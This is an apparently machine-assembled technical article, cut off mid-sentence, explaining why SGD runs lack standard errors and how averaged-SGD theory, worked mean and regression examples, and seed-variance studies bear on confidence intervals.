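# Standard errors and confidence intervals for parameters fitted by stochastic gradient descent

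## Stochastic gradient descent, standard errors and the shape of an objective

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an algorithm for fitting the parameters of a statistical or machine-learning model. It starts from a guess, and at each step it takes one data point, or a small random batch, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that data. Most researchers trace the method to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who used it to solve a more general problem in 1951. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), several communities have since reinvented it under names such as "least mean squares", "backpropagation" and "online learning".

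SGD is appealing because it needs little computation. The time per step grows with the number of parameters but not with the size of the data set, and one pass over the data is enough. The user need not store old observations, so the method suits data that arrive one record at a time. *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives search queries and transaction records as examples.

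A run of SGD produces fitted parameters. To interpret them, a reader also needs to know how far they may lie from the values they estimate. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a standard error or a confidence interval.

### The objective and the update

Write θ for the parameters and Z for a random data point. A loss function f(θ, Z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits Z. The objective F is the expected loss over the distribution that generates the data:

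F(θ) = E[f(θ, Z)].

The target parameter θ* is the value of θ that minimises F. In linear regression, for example, a data point is a pair (a, b) of inputs and response, and the loss is ½(aᵀθ − b)². If b equals aᵀθ* plus noise uncorrelated with a, the minimiser of F is the true coefficient vector. If the true relation is not linear, the target is the best linear fit under squared loss.

F differs from the average loss over the n observations in hand, which the machine-learning literature calls the empirical risk. The minimiser of the empirical risk varies from sample to sample, while θ* is fixed. SGD optimises F if it uses each observation once, as a fresh draw, and the empirical risk if it cycles many times through a stored data set. Most of the theory of standard errors for SGD concerns the single pass.

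The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. SGD steps against it:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − ηₖ ∇f(θₖ₋₁, Zₖ).

Here θₖ is the k-th iterate and ηₖ is the step size. The gradient on a single observation is a noisy estimate of ∇F(θ) that is correct on average. The gradient of F is zero at θ*, but the gradients on individual observations are not, so an iterate that lands exactly on θ* moves off it at the next step.

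Decreasing step sizes are the classical remedy. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reviews the usual conditions, which are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the iterates travel any distance from a bad starting point, and the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise bounded. Step sizes of the form ηₖ = ηk^(−α), with constant η and ½ < α ≤ 1, satisfy both conditions.

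Users can also average. Averaged SGD, or the Polyak-Ruppert average, returns the running mean of the iterates,

θ̄ₙ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/n,

in place of the last one. Boris Polyak and David Ruppert arrived at the idea independently around 1990. Single iterates jitter around the target, and averaging cancels much of the jitter. It adds almost no cost, since the new average depends only on the old average and the new iterate. One drawback is that the early iterates, which may be far from θ*, enter the average too, and for that reason some users average only the last part of the run.

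### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard deviation describes how widely individual data points scatter, while the standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if someone repeatedly collected the data and fitted the model. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the two among the most common data-entry errors in such reviews. The six values 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the standard error of their mean is 1.2/√6, or about 0.5. With a hundred times as many observations from the same source, the standard deviation would stay near 1.2, but the standard error would fall to about 0.05.

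A confidence interval is a range built from an estimate and its standard error. If the estimate is approximately normal around its target, it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the target in about 95% of repetitions, so the interval "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" contains the target equally often. The share of repetitions in which an interval contains the target is called its coverage.

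Coverage is a property of the procedure, not of any one interval it produces. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure. It draws two observations from a continuous population and reports the whole real line as the interval for the mean if the first is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The coverage is exactly 50%, yet anyone who looks at a reported interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean. An observed 95% interval likewise either contains the target or does not, and the 95% is the long-run proportion of such intervals that contain it.

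According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 95% confidence interval contains the true parameter in 95% of repeated samples only if every assumption behind the computation is correct. When one fails, an interval with a nominal level of 95% may have an actual coverage of 80% or 30%. Researchers check the actual coverage by simulation. They choose a θ*, generate many data sets from it, fit each one and count how often the interval contains θ*.

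A good confidence interval has the right coverage and is short, since even the whole real line covers the parameter but is useless. Chen and colleagues criticize intervals built from general error bounds for SGD as too wide, because such bounds give only an upper limit on the probability of a large error. They instead require asymptotic exactness, meaning that the actual coverage converges to the nominal level as n grows.

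### How classical software finds a standard error

Standard packages obtain standard errors from two quantities at the fitted value, the curvature of the objective and the noise in the gradient. With a single parameter the argument is short. Let A be the second derivative of F at θ* and let S be the variance of the gradient on one observation at θ*. The average gradient over n observations at θ* should be zero, but it misses by a random amount with standard deviation √(S/n). The minimiser of the empirical risk shifts to make up for the miss, and the shift is approximately the miss divided by the curvature. The standard error is therefore about

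√S / (A√n).

The confidence interval widens with gradient noise and narrows with curvature. With several parameters, the curvature A becomes the Hessian matrix, the gradient variance S becomes a covariance matrix, and the covariance of the estimate becomes A⁻¹SA⁻¹/n. Statisticians call A⁻¹SA⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. Under suitable conditions, it is also the limiting covariance of √n times the error of the averaged SGD estimate.

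Ordinary least squares regression is the easiest case. Suppose there is one input a with mean square 4, and the noise in the response is independent of a with standard deviation 2. The curvature A is the mean square of a, so A = 4. The gradient at the target is −a times the noise, so S = 4 × 4 = 16. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 4/(4 × 100) = 0.01. Regression software computes the same number by multiplying the estimated noise variance by the inverse of the inputs' cross-product matrix and taking the square roots of the diagonal entries.

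Maximum likelihood uses the negative log-likelihood as its loss, so the minimiser of the empirical risk is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. This value is the estimate of θ*. If the model is correct, Chen and colleagues show that A and S are equal and the sandwich reduces to A⁻¹, so the curvature alone is enough. The `mle` function in R works this way, finding the minimum and inverting the Hessian there. The R Project's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation* help page leaves it to the user to ensure that the likelihood is correct and that the large-sample theory applies.

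The statistics package Stata offers both versions in its structural-equation commands. Stata's *Robust and clustered standard errors* describes a default that uses second derivatives of the log-likelihood and a "robust" option that uses the sandwich. The default is valid when the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution, while the robust option requires only independence. When the stricter assumptions hold, the robust standard errors vary more from sample to sample than the default ones.

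All of these recipes evaluate A and S at a minimum, and all of them divide by A.

### The shape of an objective

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. For F(x, y) = x² + 3y², the gradient is (2x, 6y), and the Hessian has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so F curves three times as sharply along y as along x. The table defines the other terms.

| Term | Definition | Example |
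|---|---|---|
| Convex | The straight line between any two points of the graph never runs below the graph | x⁴ |
| Strongly convex | F curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, everywhere | x² |
| Local minimum | No nearby point has a lower value, though a distant one may | (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, near x = 0.96 |
| Saddle point | The gradient is zero, but F rises in some directions and falls in others | x² − y², at the origin |
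| Flat direction | A direction along which F does not change at its minimum | (x + y − 1)², along the line x + y = 1 |

Strong convexity is the stricter of the two convexity conditions. The function x⁴ has a single minimum at zero but is not strongly convex, because its second derivative there is zero, and computing √S/(A√n) would mean dividing by zero. Strongly convex functions need not be quadratic. *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov, 2026) uses x²/2 + (x − sin x)/2, whose second derivative, 1 + ½ sin x, varies with x but always lies between ½ and 3/2.

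A strongly convex function on the whole parameter space has exactly one minimum, and its gradient is zero only there. Without convexity, a zero gradient does not guarantee a global minimum. In the table's example of a local minimum, the function has a second, lower minimum near x = −1.04. Each minimum has a basin, the region from which gradient descent leads to it. Ordinary statistical models also produce objectives with more than one minimum. Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri (2023), in *Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator*, show one for an unequal mixture of two normal distributions, where the best fit is at (3, 0) and a worse local optimum is at (−3, 0).

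The saddle in the table is a strict saddle, a point with zero gradient where F curves downwards in at least one direction. The saddle of x² − y⁴ at the origin is not strict, because the second derivative along y is zero there, even though the function decreases along y away from the origin.

A regression has the flat direction shown in the table when the same column appears twice among its inputs. The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, so infinitely many pairs fit equally well. The Hessian A of (x + y − 1)² has no inverse, so the sandwich covariance does not exist.

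On a quadratic function, one noiseless gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance from the stationary point along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 shrinks the distance by a tenth each step, a curvature of −1 increases it by a tenth, and a curvature of zero leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent therefore approaches a minimum, moves away from a saddle along its downward direction, and does not correct errors along a flat direction.

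### A worked example: estimating a mean

The simplest use of SGD is to estimate the mean of a population from a stream of observations y₁, y₂, and so on. The loss is ½(θ − y)², the gradient on one observation is θ − y, and F is strongly convex with curvature 1 and its minimum at the population mean. With step size 1/k the update is

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − (1/k)(θₖ₋₁ − yₖ) = ((k − 1)/k) θₖ₋₁ + (1/k) yₖ.

The first step has size 1, so it removes the effect of the starting value and gives θ₁ = y₁. The second gives θ₂ = (y₁ + y₂)/2. In general, if θₖ₋₁ is the mean of the first k − 1 observations, then (k − 1)θₖ₋₁ is their sum. Step k adds yₖ to this sum and divides by k, so θₖ is the mean of the first k observations. After n steps the last iterate is therefore exactly the sample mean. For example, if the observations are 5, 1 and 3, the iterates are 5, 3 and 3, whatever the starting value.

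The standard results for the sample mean therefore apply to this SGD run. If the observations have standard deviation σ = 2 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 2/√10,000 = 0.02, and the 95% interval is the final iterate plus or minus 0.039. The curvature recipe gives the same standard error, √4/(1 × 100) = 0.02, with A = 1 and S = σ² = 4. A user who does not know σ can estimate it in the same pass from a running sum of squares. In expectation, the final iterate's loss exceeds the minimum by σ²/(2n), here 0.0002, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that no estimator could have done better with the same draws.

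The result depends on a match between the step size and the curvature. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 leaves the data and the target unchanged but lowers the curvature to 0.1. With step size 1/k, each step then multiplies the old error by 1 − 0.1/k, and about 37% of the initial error remains after 10,000 steps. A run that started 10 units from the mean would end, on average, 3.7 units away, and an interval of plus or minus 0.039 around its last iterate would almost never contain the target. In most models the user does not know the curvature in advance, and it varies with direction and parameter value. The objective may also have more than one minimum. The general problem is to find whether anything can replace σ/√n in those cases and, if so, what.

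## Why an SGD run yields an estimate without a standard error

The standard error of a mean is unusually easy to compute, because a running sum of squares is enough to get σ/√n. In most models the standard error depends on the sandwich covariance A⁻¹SA⁻¹, and an SGD run computes neither A nor S at the target. Singh and Shukla (2026), in *Scalable Statistical Inference in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore treat the point estimate as half of the job. The other half is to estimate the covariance or use a statistic in which it cancels.

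### What a single pass leaves out

A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated runs, and one run gives only one estimate. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the direct remedy of doing many independent runs naive. Two hundred runs of 10,000 observations each use two million observations. It would be better to put them all into one run, whose standard error would be about 14 times smaller than that of a run on 10,000.

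The iterates within a single run cannot replace independent repeated runs, because each iterate is computed from the previous one. Lam and Wang (2023), in *Resampling Stochastic Gradient Descent Cheaply for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, consider this serial dependence one of the main obstacles to a valid standard error.

SGD also doesn't compute the curvature, because it uses only gradients. Lam and Wang point out that backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives first derivatives but not the Hessian. The Hessian has d² entries for d parameters, so it would have 100 million for a model with 10,000 parameters.

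Classical software avoids these problems by going back to the data and evaluating A and S at the fitted value. A streaming user cannot do this because, as Chen and colleagues observe, the averaged estimate exists only when the run ends, and by then the algorithm has discarded the observations.

The bootstrap has the same problem unless the user stores the data. It draws n observations with replacement, refits the model, repeats this many times and uses the spread of the results to estimate the standard error. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that the usual version does not apply to SGD that processes one observation at a time. Lam and Wang do rerun SGD on resampled data, but their offline method can start only after all the data have arrived.

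### The spread of the iterates is not the standard error

It is tempting to treat the iterates as a sample and compute a standard error from their scatter. The mean problem shows what goes wrong. Take σ = 2 and n = 10,000 as before, but hold the step size at η = 0.1. The update becomes

θₖ = 0.9 θₖ₋₁ + 0.1 yₖ.

Let v be the variance of an iterate once the effect of the starting value has faded. The new observation yₖ is independent of θₖ₋₁, so v = 0.81v + 0.01 × 4. This gives v = 0.04/0.19 = 0.2105, so an iterate has standard deviation 0.459. For a general step size η, v = ησ²/(2 − η).

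If the 10,000 iterates were independent, their average would have standard error 0.459/√10,000 = 0.0046. To find the true figure, solve the update for the observation:

yₖ = θₖ₋₁ + (θₖ − θₖ₋₁)/η.

Averaging both sides over k = 1, …, n makes the differences telescope, and a little rearrangement gives

θ̄ₙ = ȳₙ − ((1 − η)/(ηn)) (θₙ − θ₀),

where ȳₙ is the sample mean. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical inference using SGD*, use the same decomposition into a mean of the draws and an edge term. Here the factor in front of the edge term is 9/10,000. If the run starts near the target, θₙ − θ₀ is rarely larger than 2, so the edge term is rarely larger than 0.002. The averaged estimate is therefore almost exactly the sample mean, and its standard error is 2/√10,000 = 0.020.

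The interval based on 0.0046 extends 1.96 × 0.0046 = 0.0090 on each side, which is 0.45 true standard errors. A normal variable falls within 0.45 standard deviations of its centre about 35% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval has about 35% coverage.

Correlation accounts for the whole discrepancy. Iterates j steps apart have correlation 0.9ʲ, which multiplies the variance of their average by

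1 + 2(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 19.

The 10,000 iterates carry as much information about the mean as 10,000/19, or about 526, independent iterates would, and 0.459/√526 is again 0.020. The table repeats the calculation for other step sizes with the same 10,000 observations.

| Step size η | Standard deviation of one iterate | Standard error if the iterates were independent | True standard error | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
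|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.0200 | 0.020 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 0.0115 | 0.020 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.0046 | 0.020 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.142 | 0.0014 | 0.020 | 11% |

At step size 1, each iterate is the latest observation, so the iterates are independent. Smaller steps produce a smoother path and a worse interval. *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (2023) finds the same pattern in a more general setting, where the iterates decorrelate more slowly as the step size falls. Decreasing the step size during the run does not help, because the correlation then lasts longer as the run goes on.

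Using the raw spread of 0.459 as the standard error instead gives a value 23 times too large, and the spread does not shrink with more data. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap*, show that constant-step iterates on a strongly convex objective keep oscillating with a magnitude of order √η, while the error of their average around its own limit falls as 1/√k after k steps. On a quadratic objective such as this one, that limit is θ*.

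*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that the long-run spread of the iterates depends on the user's choice of learning rate, batch size and preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. In *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016) use this dependence to tune SGD until the spread of its iterates matches a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that describes uncertainty about a parameter given the data.

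In the mean problem, the long-run spread of the iterates equals the standard error σ/√n when η = 2/(n + 1), here about 0.0002. With a step this small, 10,000 updates are too few to reach the long-run distribution, and about 14% of the starting error remains. With several parameters, the spread matches the standard error in a direction with curvature λ when the step size is roughly 2/(λn), so no single step size works for directions with different curvatures. Rescaling each direction separately requires the curvature, which SGD never computes.

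Li and colleagues ran into the correlation problem in simulations. They averaged segments of consecutive iterates and built 95% intervals from the rescaled spread of the averages. In a logistic regression with ten coefficients and 1,000 observations, segments of 2,500 iterates at step size 0.1 gave 93.9% coverage, close to the bootstrap's 93.2%. With segments of 100 iterates at step size 0.004, coverage fell to 31.2%, and the intervals were a fifth as long as the bootstrap's. In such short segments the edge term is large and offsets most of the variation in the draws.

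### Why a convergence bound is not a confidence interval

Error bounds for SGD give only an upper limit on the probability of a large error, so intervals built from them are too wide. These intervals usually come from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a positive value t with probability at most its mean divided by t. In the mean problem, the averaged estimate above has a mean squared error of 0.0004. Applying the inequality to the squared error shows that the absolute error exceeds t with probability at most 0.0004/t². Setting this limit to 5% gives t = 0.089, so the interval extends 0.089 on either side of the estimate.

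An interval of plus or minus 0.089 is more than twice as wide as the exact interval of plus or minus 0.039, and its actual coverage is above 99.999%.

The interval is even wider when there are many parameters. Chen and colleagues note that the bounds in the SGD literature usually control the length of the whole error vector, which is of order √(d/n), while the error in any one coordinate is of order 1/√n. Suppose the user estimates 100 independent means, each with σ = 2, from 10,000 observations. The expected squared length of the error vector is 100 × 0.0004 = 0.04, and the same argument now gives t = 0.89. For any one mean, this interval is 23 times as wide as it needs to be.

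These calculations also assumed that the user knew the mean squared error. Published bounds often contain quantities that nobody running the algorithm knows. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, recall one for least squares, in which the expected excess loss of the averaged estimate is at most, up to universal constants,

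σ²d/n + ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(ηn).

The last term contains the distance from the starting point to the target, which is what the user is trying to find out.

A tight bound on the loss can also allow a large error in the parameters if the curvature is small. Near a minimum with curvature λ, an excess loss of ε corresponds to a parameter error of √(2ε/λ). An excess loss of 0.0002 means an error of 0.02 when the curvature is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0.01.

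### Which randomness an interval describes

The meaning of a standard error depends on what is drawn anew in each hypothetical repetition. SGD runs can differ in the data, the order or resampling of the data, and the random starting point. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021) calls the effect of the data "data variability" and the combined effect of the other two "procedural variability".

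Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separate the two with the law of total variance. For an estimate θ̂ and a data set D,

Var(θ̂) = E[Var(θ̂ | D)] + Var(E[θ̂ | D]).

The variance of an SGD estimate is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance between runs on the same data, averaged over data sets. The second is the variance between data sets of the average over runs. The common practice of running several seeds on one training set estimates only the first.

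The spread across reshuffled runs can be a misleading measure of the standard error. In the mean problem, the standard error is 0.020. With step size 1/k, one pass returns the sample mean whatever the order and the starting value, so reshuffled runs on the same data have zero spread. With a constant step size of 0.1, the last iterates of those runs have a standard deviation of about 0.459, which is 23 times the standard error.

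For an objective with one minimum, the cases are as follows.

| What each repetition redraws | What stays fixed | What an interval based on the spread covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data, order and start | Nothing | The population target θ* |
| Order or resampling, and start | The data set | The minimiser of the loss on that data set |
| Start only | The data set and its order | The average result for that data and order |

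The random start matters little in a strongly convex problem. In the run with η = 0.1, a start 10 units from the mean shifts the average by 9/10,000 × 10 = 0.009, a little under half a standard error. That shift lowers the coverage of an otherwise correct 95% interval to about 93%. Discarding the early iterates removes the shift.

In neural networks, however, the variances from different sources of randomness do not seem to add up. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the spread of test accuracy over thousands of runs on a fixed training set. The standard deviation was 0.160 percentage points when the initialisation, the data order and the random image alterations all varied, and 0.158 when only the initialisation varied. If the variances were additive, fixing the other two sources should have reduced the total much more.

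Other experiments gave similar results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters and found a standard deviation in the loss of 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between them mean little. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, varying only the training noise produced 77% of the full standard deviation of the quality score, varying only the initialisation produced 67%, and varying only the data order produced 51%. Adding the three variances gives a standard deviation 14% larger than the one observed.

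A small disturbance from any one source is apparently enough to change the course of training, so a user cannot divide the spread among the sources. All three experiments also held the training data fixed and measured performance rather than parameters, so their figures are not standard errors for the weights.

Rerunning SGD with different seeds on a fixed data set misses the variance that comes from the choice of training set, and how much it misses depends on the model. Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten training sets. The variance due to optimisation fell as the networks grew wider, and in wide networks most of the variance in the predictions came from the training set.

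Averaging over seeds does not recover the data variance either. Huang and colleagues show that an ensemble of m networks, trained on the same data with independent seeds, divides the procedural variance by m but leaves the data variance unchanged. They have since called two of the paper's assumptions too restrictive, but this result follows from the law of total variance alone. Estimating the data variance by brute force requires resampling the data many times and training several networks on each resample. With 50 resamples and 10 seeds for each, that takes 500 training runs.

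The finite size of real data sets is a further limit. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that each repetition should ideally use a new sample from the true distribution, but in practice researchers can only split or resample the one data set they have.

### One pass and many passes

When SGD makes a single pass over fresh observations, each step draws a new data point from the population, so the noise in SGD is the sampling noise. The error of the averaged estimate already reflects that noise. When SGD draws from a stored data set, the noise from those draws is distinct from the noise from sampling the data set itself.

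Suppose a user runs averaged SGD for a million steps on the 10,000 stored observations of the mean problem, drawing one at random with replacement at each step. The result varies from run to run around the sample mean, the minimiser on the training set, with standard deviation 2/√1,000,000 = 0.002. The sample mean is typically 0.020 from the population mean, and running more steps does not reduce that distance.

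The noise on a fixed data set is still informative, because the variance of the stored observations estimates the variance of the population. Li and colleagues use this by multiplying each average's deviation from the training-set minimiser by √(t/n), where t is the number of single-observation steps in the average and n is the number of stored observations. Here the factor is √(1,000,000/10,000) = 10, which turns 0.002 into the correct standard error of 0.020. Their theorem assumes a convex objective with positive curvature at its minimum, a small step size and gradients that are correct on average given the data.

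Most practical code reshuffles the data, visiting every observation exactly once per pass in random order, which breaks the last assumption. In the mean problem every complete pass then has the same average, so almost no run-to-run spread is left to rescale. More generally, at a constant step size η, the mean squared distance from the solution on the stored data is of order η under sampling with replacement and of order η² under reshuffling (Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal, 2026, *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*). Reshuffling therefore optimises better, but the uncertainty about the population is the same under both schemes.

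A cruder mistake is to count steps as observations. A user who makes two passes over the data and uses 2/√20,000 as the standard error gets a 95% interval with about 83% coverage. With the same mistake, coverage falls to 46% after ten passes and 16% after a hundred.

The single-pass theory does not carry over to repeated data either, because its proofs fail as soon as SGD processes an observation twice, as Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues explain. On the first visit, the gradient is correct on average for the population objective F because the current iterate is independent of the observation, but by the second visit the iterate depends on it. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues instead compare SGD with gradient descent on the full data set. Given the data, the difference between the two comes only from resampling.

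Several passes can still be useful. For least squares, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show that one pass of averaged SGD is statistically optimal on "easy" problems, including ordinary low-dimensional ones, while on some harder problems the best number of passes grows with the sample size. Their standard hard example fits a step function with smooth functions. No parameter value in that model attains the minimum, so the extra passes improve prediction, but there is no θ* for a confidence interval to cover.

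*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that stopping early can increase the loss even in finite-dimensional linear regression. For the step-size schedules it studies, the excess loss after one pass is at least of order κσ²d/N, where N is the number of observations and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Since κ can be arbitrarily large, one pass can be arbitrarily far from optimal. With a suitable schedule, the excess loss after many passes approaches σ²d/(2N).

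After enough passes, the estimate is close to the empirical risk minimiser, and the user can compute the classical standard error from the stored data. The n in the formula is the number of distinct observations, however many steps the run took. For the mean problem, σ²d/(2N) is 0.0002, which a single pass with step size 1/k also achieves.

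## The limiting distribution of averaged SGD when there is one minimum

In the mean problem, the average of the iterates equals the sample mean apart from a small edge term, so its standard error is σ/√n. Similarly, for smooth, strongly convex objectives, the error of averaged SGD is to leading order an average of n terms, one for each observation, and the sandwich covariance is the covariance of each term.

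### From single iterates to averages

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, gave a way to find the setting at which an experiment's average response equals a chosen value, when the experimenter sees only noisy responses. In one application, each subject either responds to a dose or does not, and the experimenter wants the dose at which half of the subjects respond. The experimenter lowers the dose after each response and raises it after each non-response, with the nth change proportional to 1/n. SGD is the case where the response is a gradient and the chosen value is zero. Robbins and Monro proved that the settings converge to the target, but they did not derive the distribution of the error or claim that the method was efficient.

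Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved that the error of a single iterate, suitably rescaled, tends to a normal distribution. In 1968 Václav Fabian extended the result to a general recursion with several parameters. Papo (2019), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff in a Sliding Window Implementation of the Stochastic Gradient Algorithm*, restates Fabian's theorem for SGD with step sizes of order k^(−α). In this case, k^(α/2)(θₖ − θ*) tends to a normal distribution whose covariance depends on the gradient noise and on the Hessian at the target. Fabian's proof requires the curvature matrices along the run to converge to a positive definite matrix, which *Cyclic Stochastic Optimization* (2017) identifies as a critical assumption.

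Fabian's rate is k^(α/2), which is slower than √k unless α = 1. Ruppert (1988) and Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky (1992) showed that averaging recovers the √n rate with α below 1. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the 1992 result definitive for strongly convex objectives.

### The theorem

Suppose that the observations Z₁, Z₂, … are independent draws from one distribution and that each one enters a single SGD step. The objective F is strongly convex and has a Hessian at θ*. Its gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The gradient noise has finite moments, and its covariance changes gradually near θ*. The step sizes are ηₖ = ηk^(−α) with η > 0 and ½ < α < 1. Then, from any starting point,

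√n (θ̄ₙ − θ*) → N(0, A⁻¹SA⁻¹) in distribution as n → ∞,

where

A = ∇²F(θ*) and S = E[∇f(θ*, Z) ∇f(θ*, Z)ᵀ].

These are the same A and S as in the classical standard error. S is a covariance because the gradient at θ* averages to zero over the population. With several parameters, dividing a gradient error g by the curvature means multiplying it by A⁻¹. If g has covariance S, then A⁻¹g has covariance A⁻¹SA⁻¹.

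For the j-th parameter, the standard error is the square root of the j-th diagonal entry of A⁻¹SA⁻¹, divided by √n. It does not depend on the starting point, η or α, which affect only how quickly the distribution approaches its limit.

Chen and colleagues verify the conditions for linear and logistic regression. They assume that the fourth moment of the gradient noise is finite. Wei, Zhu and Wu (2025), in *Weighted Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume only that the second moment is finite.

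### When the limit is the best possible

If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, averaged SGD attains the Cramér-Rao bound in the limit. The bound is I⁻¹/n, and no unbiased estimator computed from n observations has a smaller covariance. I is the Fisher information, which is the covariance of the gradient of the log-density at θ*.

With this loss, S is I by definition. The matrix A is also I, because every density integrates to one. Write ℓ = log p_θ(Z) for the log-density. Differentiating ∫p_θ(z)dz = 1 with respect to θ gives E[∇ℓ] = 0, and differentiating once more gives

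E[∇²ℓ] + E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] = 0.

Since E[∇²ℓ] = −A and E[∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] = S, the matrices A and S are equal. The sandwich covariance is then I⁻¹II⁻¹ = I⁻¹, which is the bound.

For example, in logistic regression with one standard normal input and a true coefficient of zero, the response is a fair coin flip and A = S = ¼. With 10,000 observations the standard error is √4/100 = 0.02, and no unbiased estimator has a smaller one.

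The theorem also holds when the model is wrong, but A and S then generally differ.

### What the proof takes from strong convexity

The proof relies on four premises. Strong convexity, with lower bound μ > 0 on the curvature, supplies all or part of each.

1. There is a single target. The gradient of F is zero only at θ*, so all runs converge to the same value.
2. The Hessian is invertible. Every eigenvalue of A is at least μ, so A⁻¹ exists.
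3. There is a pull back towards the target from everywhere. At every θ, ∇F(θ)ᵀ(θ − θ*) ≥ μ‖θ − θ*‖², so a small step against the average gradient brings the parameters closer to θ*.
4. The linearisation error is small. Near θ*, ‖∇F(θ) − A(θ − θ*)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ*‖² for some constant L.

The inequality in premise 4 requires the Hessian to vary smoothly near θ*, which strong convexity does not guarantee. Strong convexity does bring the iterates close enough to θ* for the inequality to apply.

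An objective can satisfy the premises without being strongly convex. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Gaussian Approximation in Wasserstein-p*, assume a unique solution, a Hessian whose eigenvalues have positive real parts, and a quadratic bound on the linearisation error near the target. They also assume the size of the iterates' errors, which a proof for strongly convex F would derive from the pull toward the target. Their observations may depend on one another, in which case the limiting covariance includes the correlation between them. Fort (2013), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Approximation with controlled Markov chain dynamics*, proves limit theorems for recursions with several targets.

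### Linearising and summing the recursion

Write Δₖ = θₖ − θ* for the error of the k-th iterate. This definition already uses premise 1, because with several minima the iterates of different runs could approach different points. Split the gradient on observation k into its population average and a noise term ξₖ:

∇f(θₖ₋₁, Zₖ) = ∇F(θₖ₋₁) − ξₖ.

Since Zₖ is a fresh draw, ξₖ has mean zero given everything that happened before step k. Probabilists call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence. The SGD update becomes

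Δₖ = Δₖ₋₁ − ηₖ∇F(θₖ₋₁) + ηₖξₖ.

The gradient of F is zero at θ*, so near θ* it is approximately linear in the error. Write ∇F(θₖ₋₁) = AΔₖ₋₁ + rₖ, where rₖ is the linearisation error. Substituting this and solving for AΔₖ₋₁ gives

AΔₖ₋₁ = (Δₖ₋₁ − Δₖ)/ηₖ + ξₖ − rₖ.

Now sum over k = 1, …, n and divide by √n:

A · (1/√n) ΣΔₖ₋₁ = (1/√n) Σ(Δₖ₋₁ − Δₖ)/ηₖ + (1/√n) Σξₖ − (1/√n) Σrₖ.

The left-hand side is A√n(θ̄ₙ − θ*), up to a difference of A(Δ₀ − Δₙ)/√n, which vanishes. The right-hand side has a boundary term, a noise term and a curvature term. The theorem follows if the boundary and curvature terms vanish and the noise term tends to N(0, S).

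### How large the errors of single iterates are

The size of Δₖ determines whether the boundary and curvature terms vanish. Squaring the update and taking expectations gives, for some constant C,

E‖Δₖ‖² ≤ (1 − 2μηₖ) E‖Δₖ₋₁‖² + Cηₖ²(1 + E‖Δₖ₋₁‖²).

The factor 1 − 2μηₖ comes from the pull back towards the target (premise 3), and the term with C comes from the noise. The squared error settles at about Cηₖ/(2μ), where the two effects balance. A typical error ‖Δₖ‖ is therefore of order √ηₖ, or k^(−α/2).

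This argument works only if the pull toward θ* acts everywhere. If it acted only near θ*, a run that started far away, or was pushed away by a few noisy gradients, might never converge to θ*.

### Why α must be below 1

If the step size were constant, the boundary term would telescope. With decreasing steps, rearranging the sum gives

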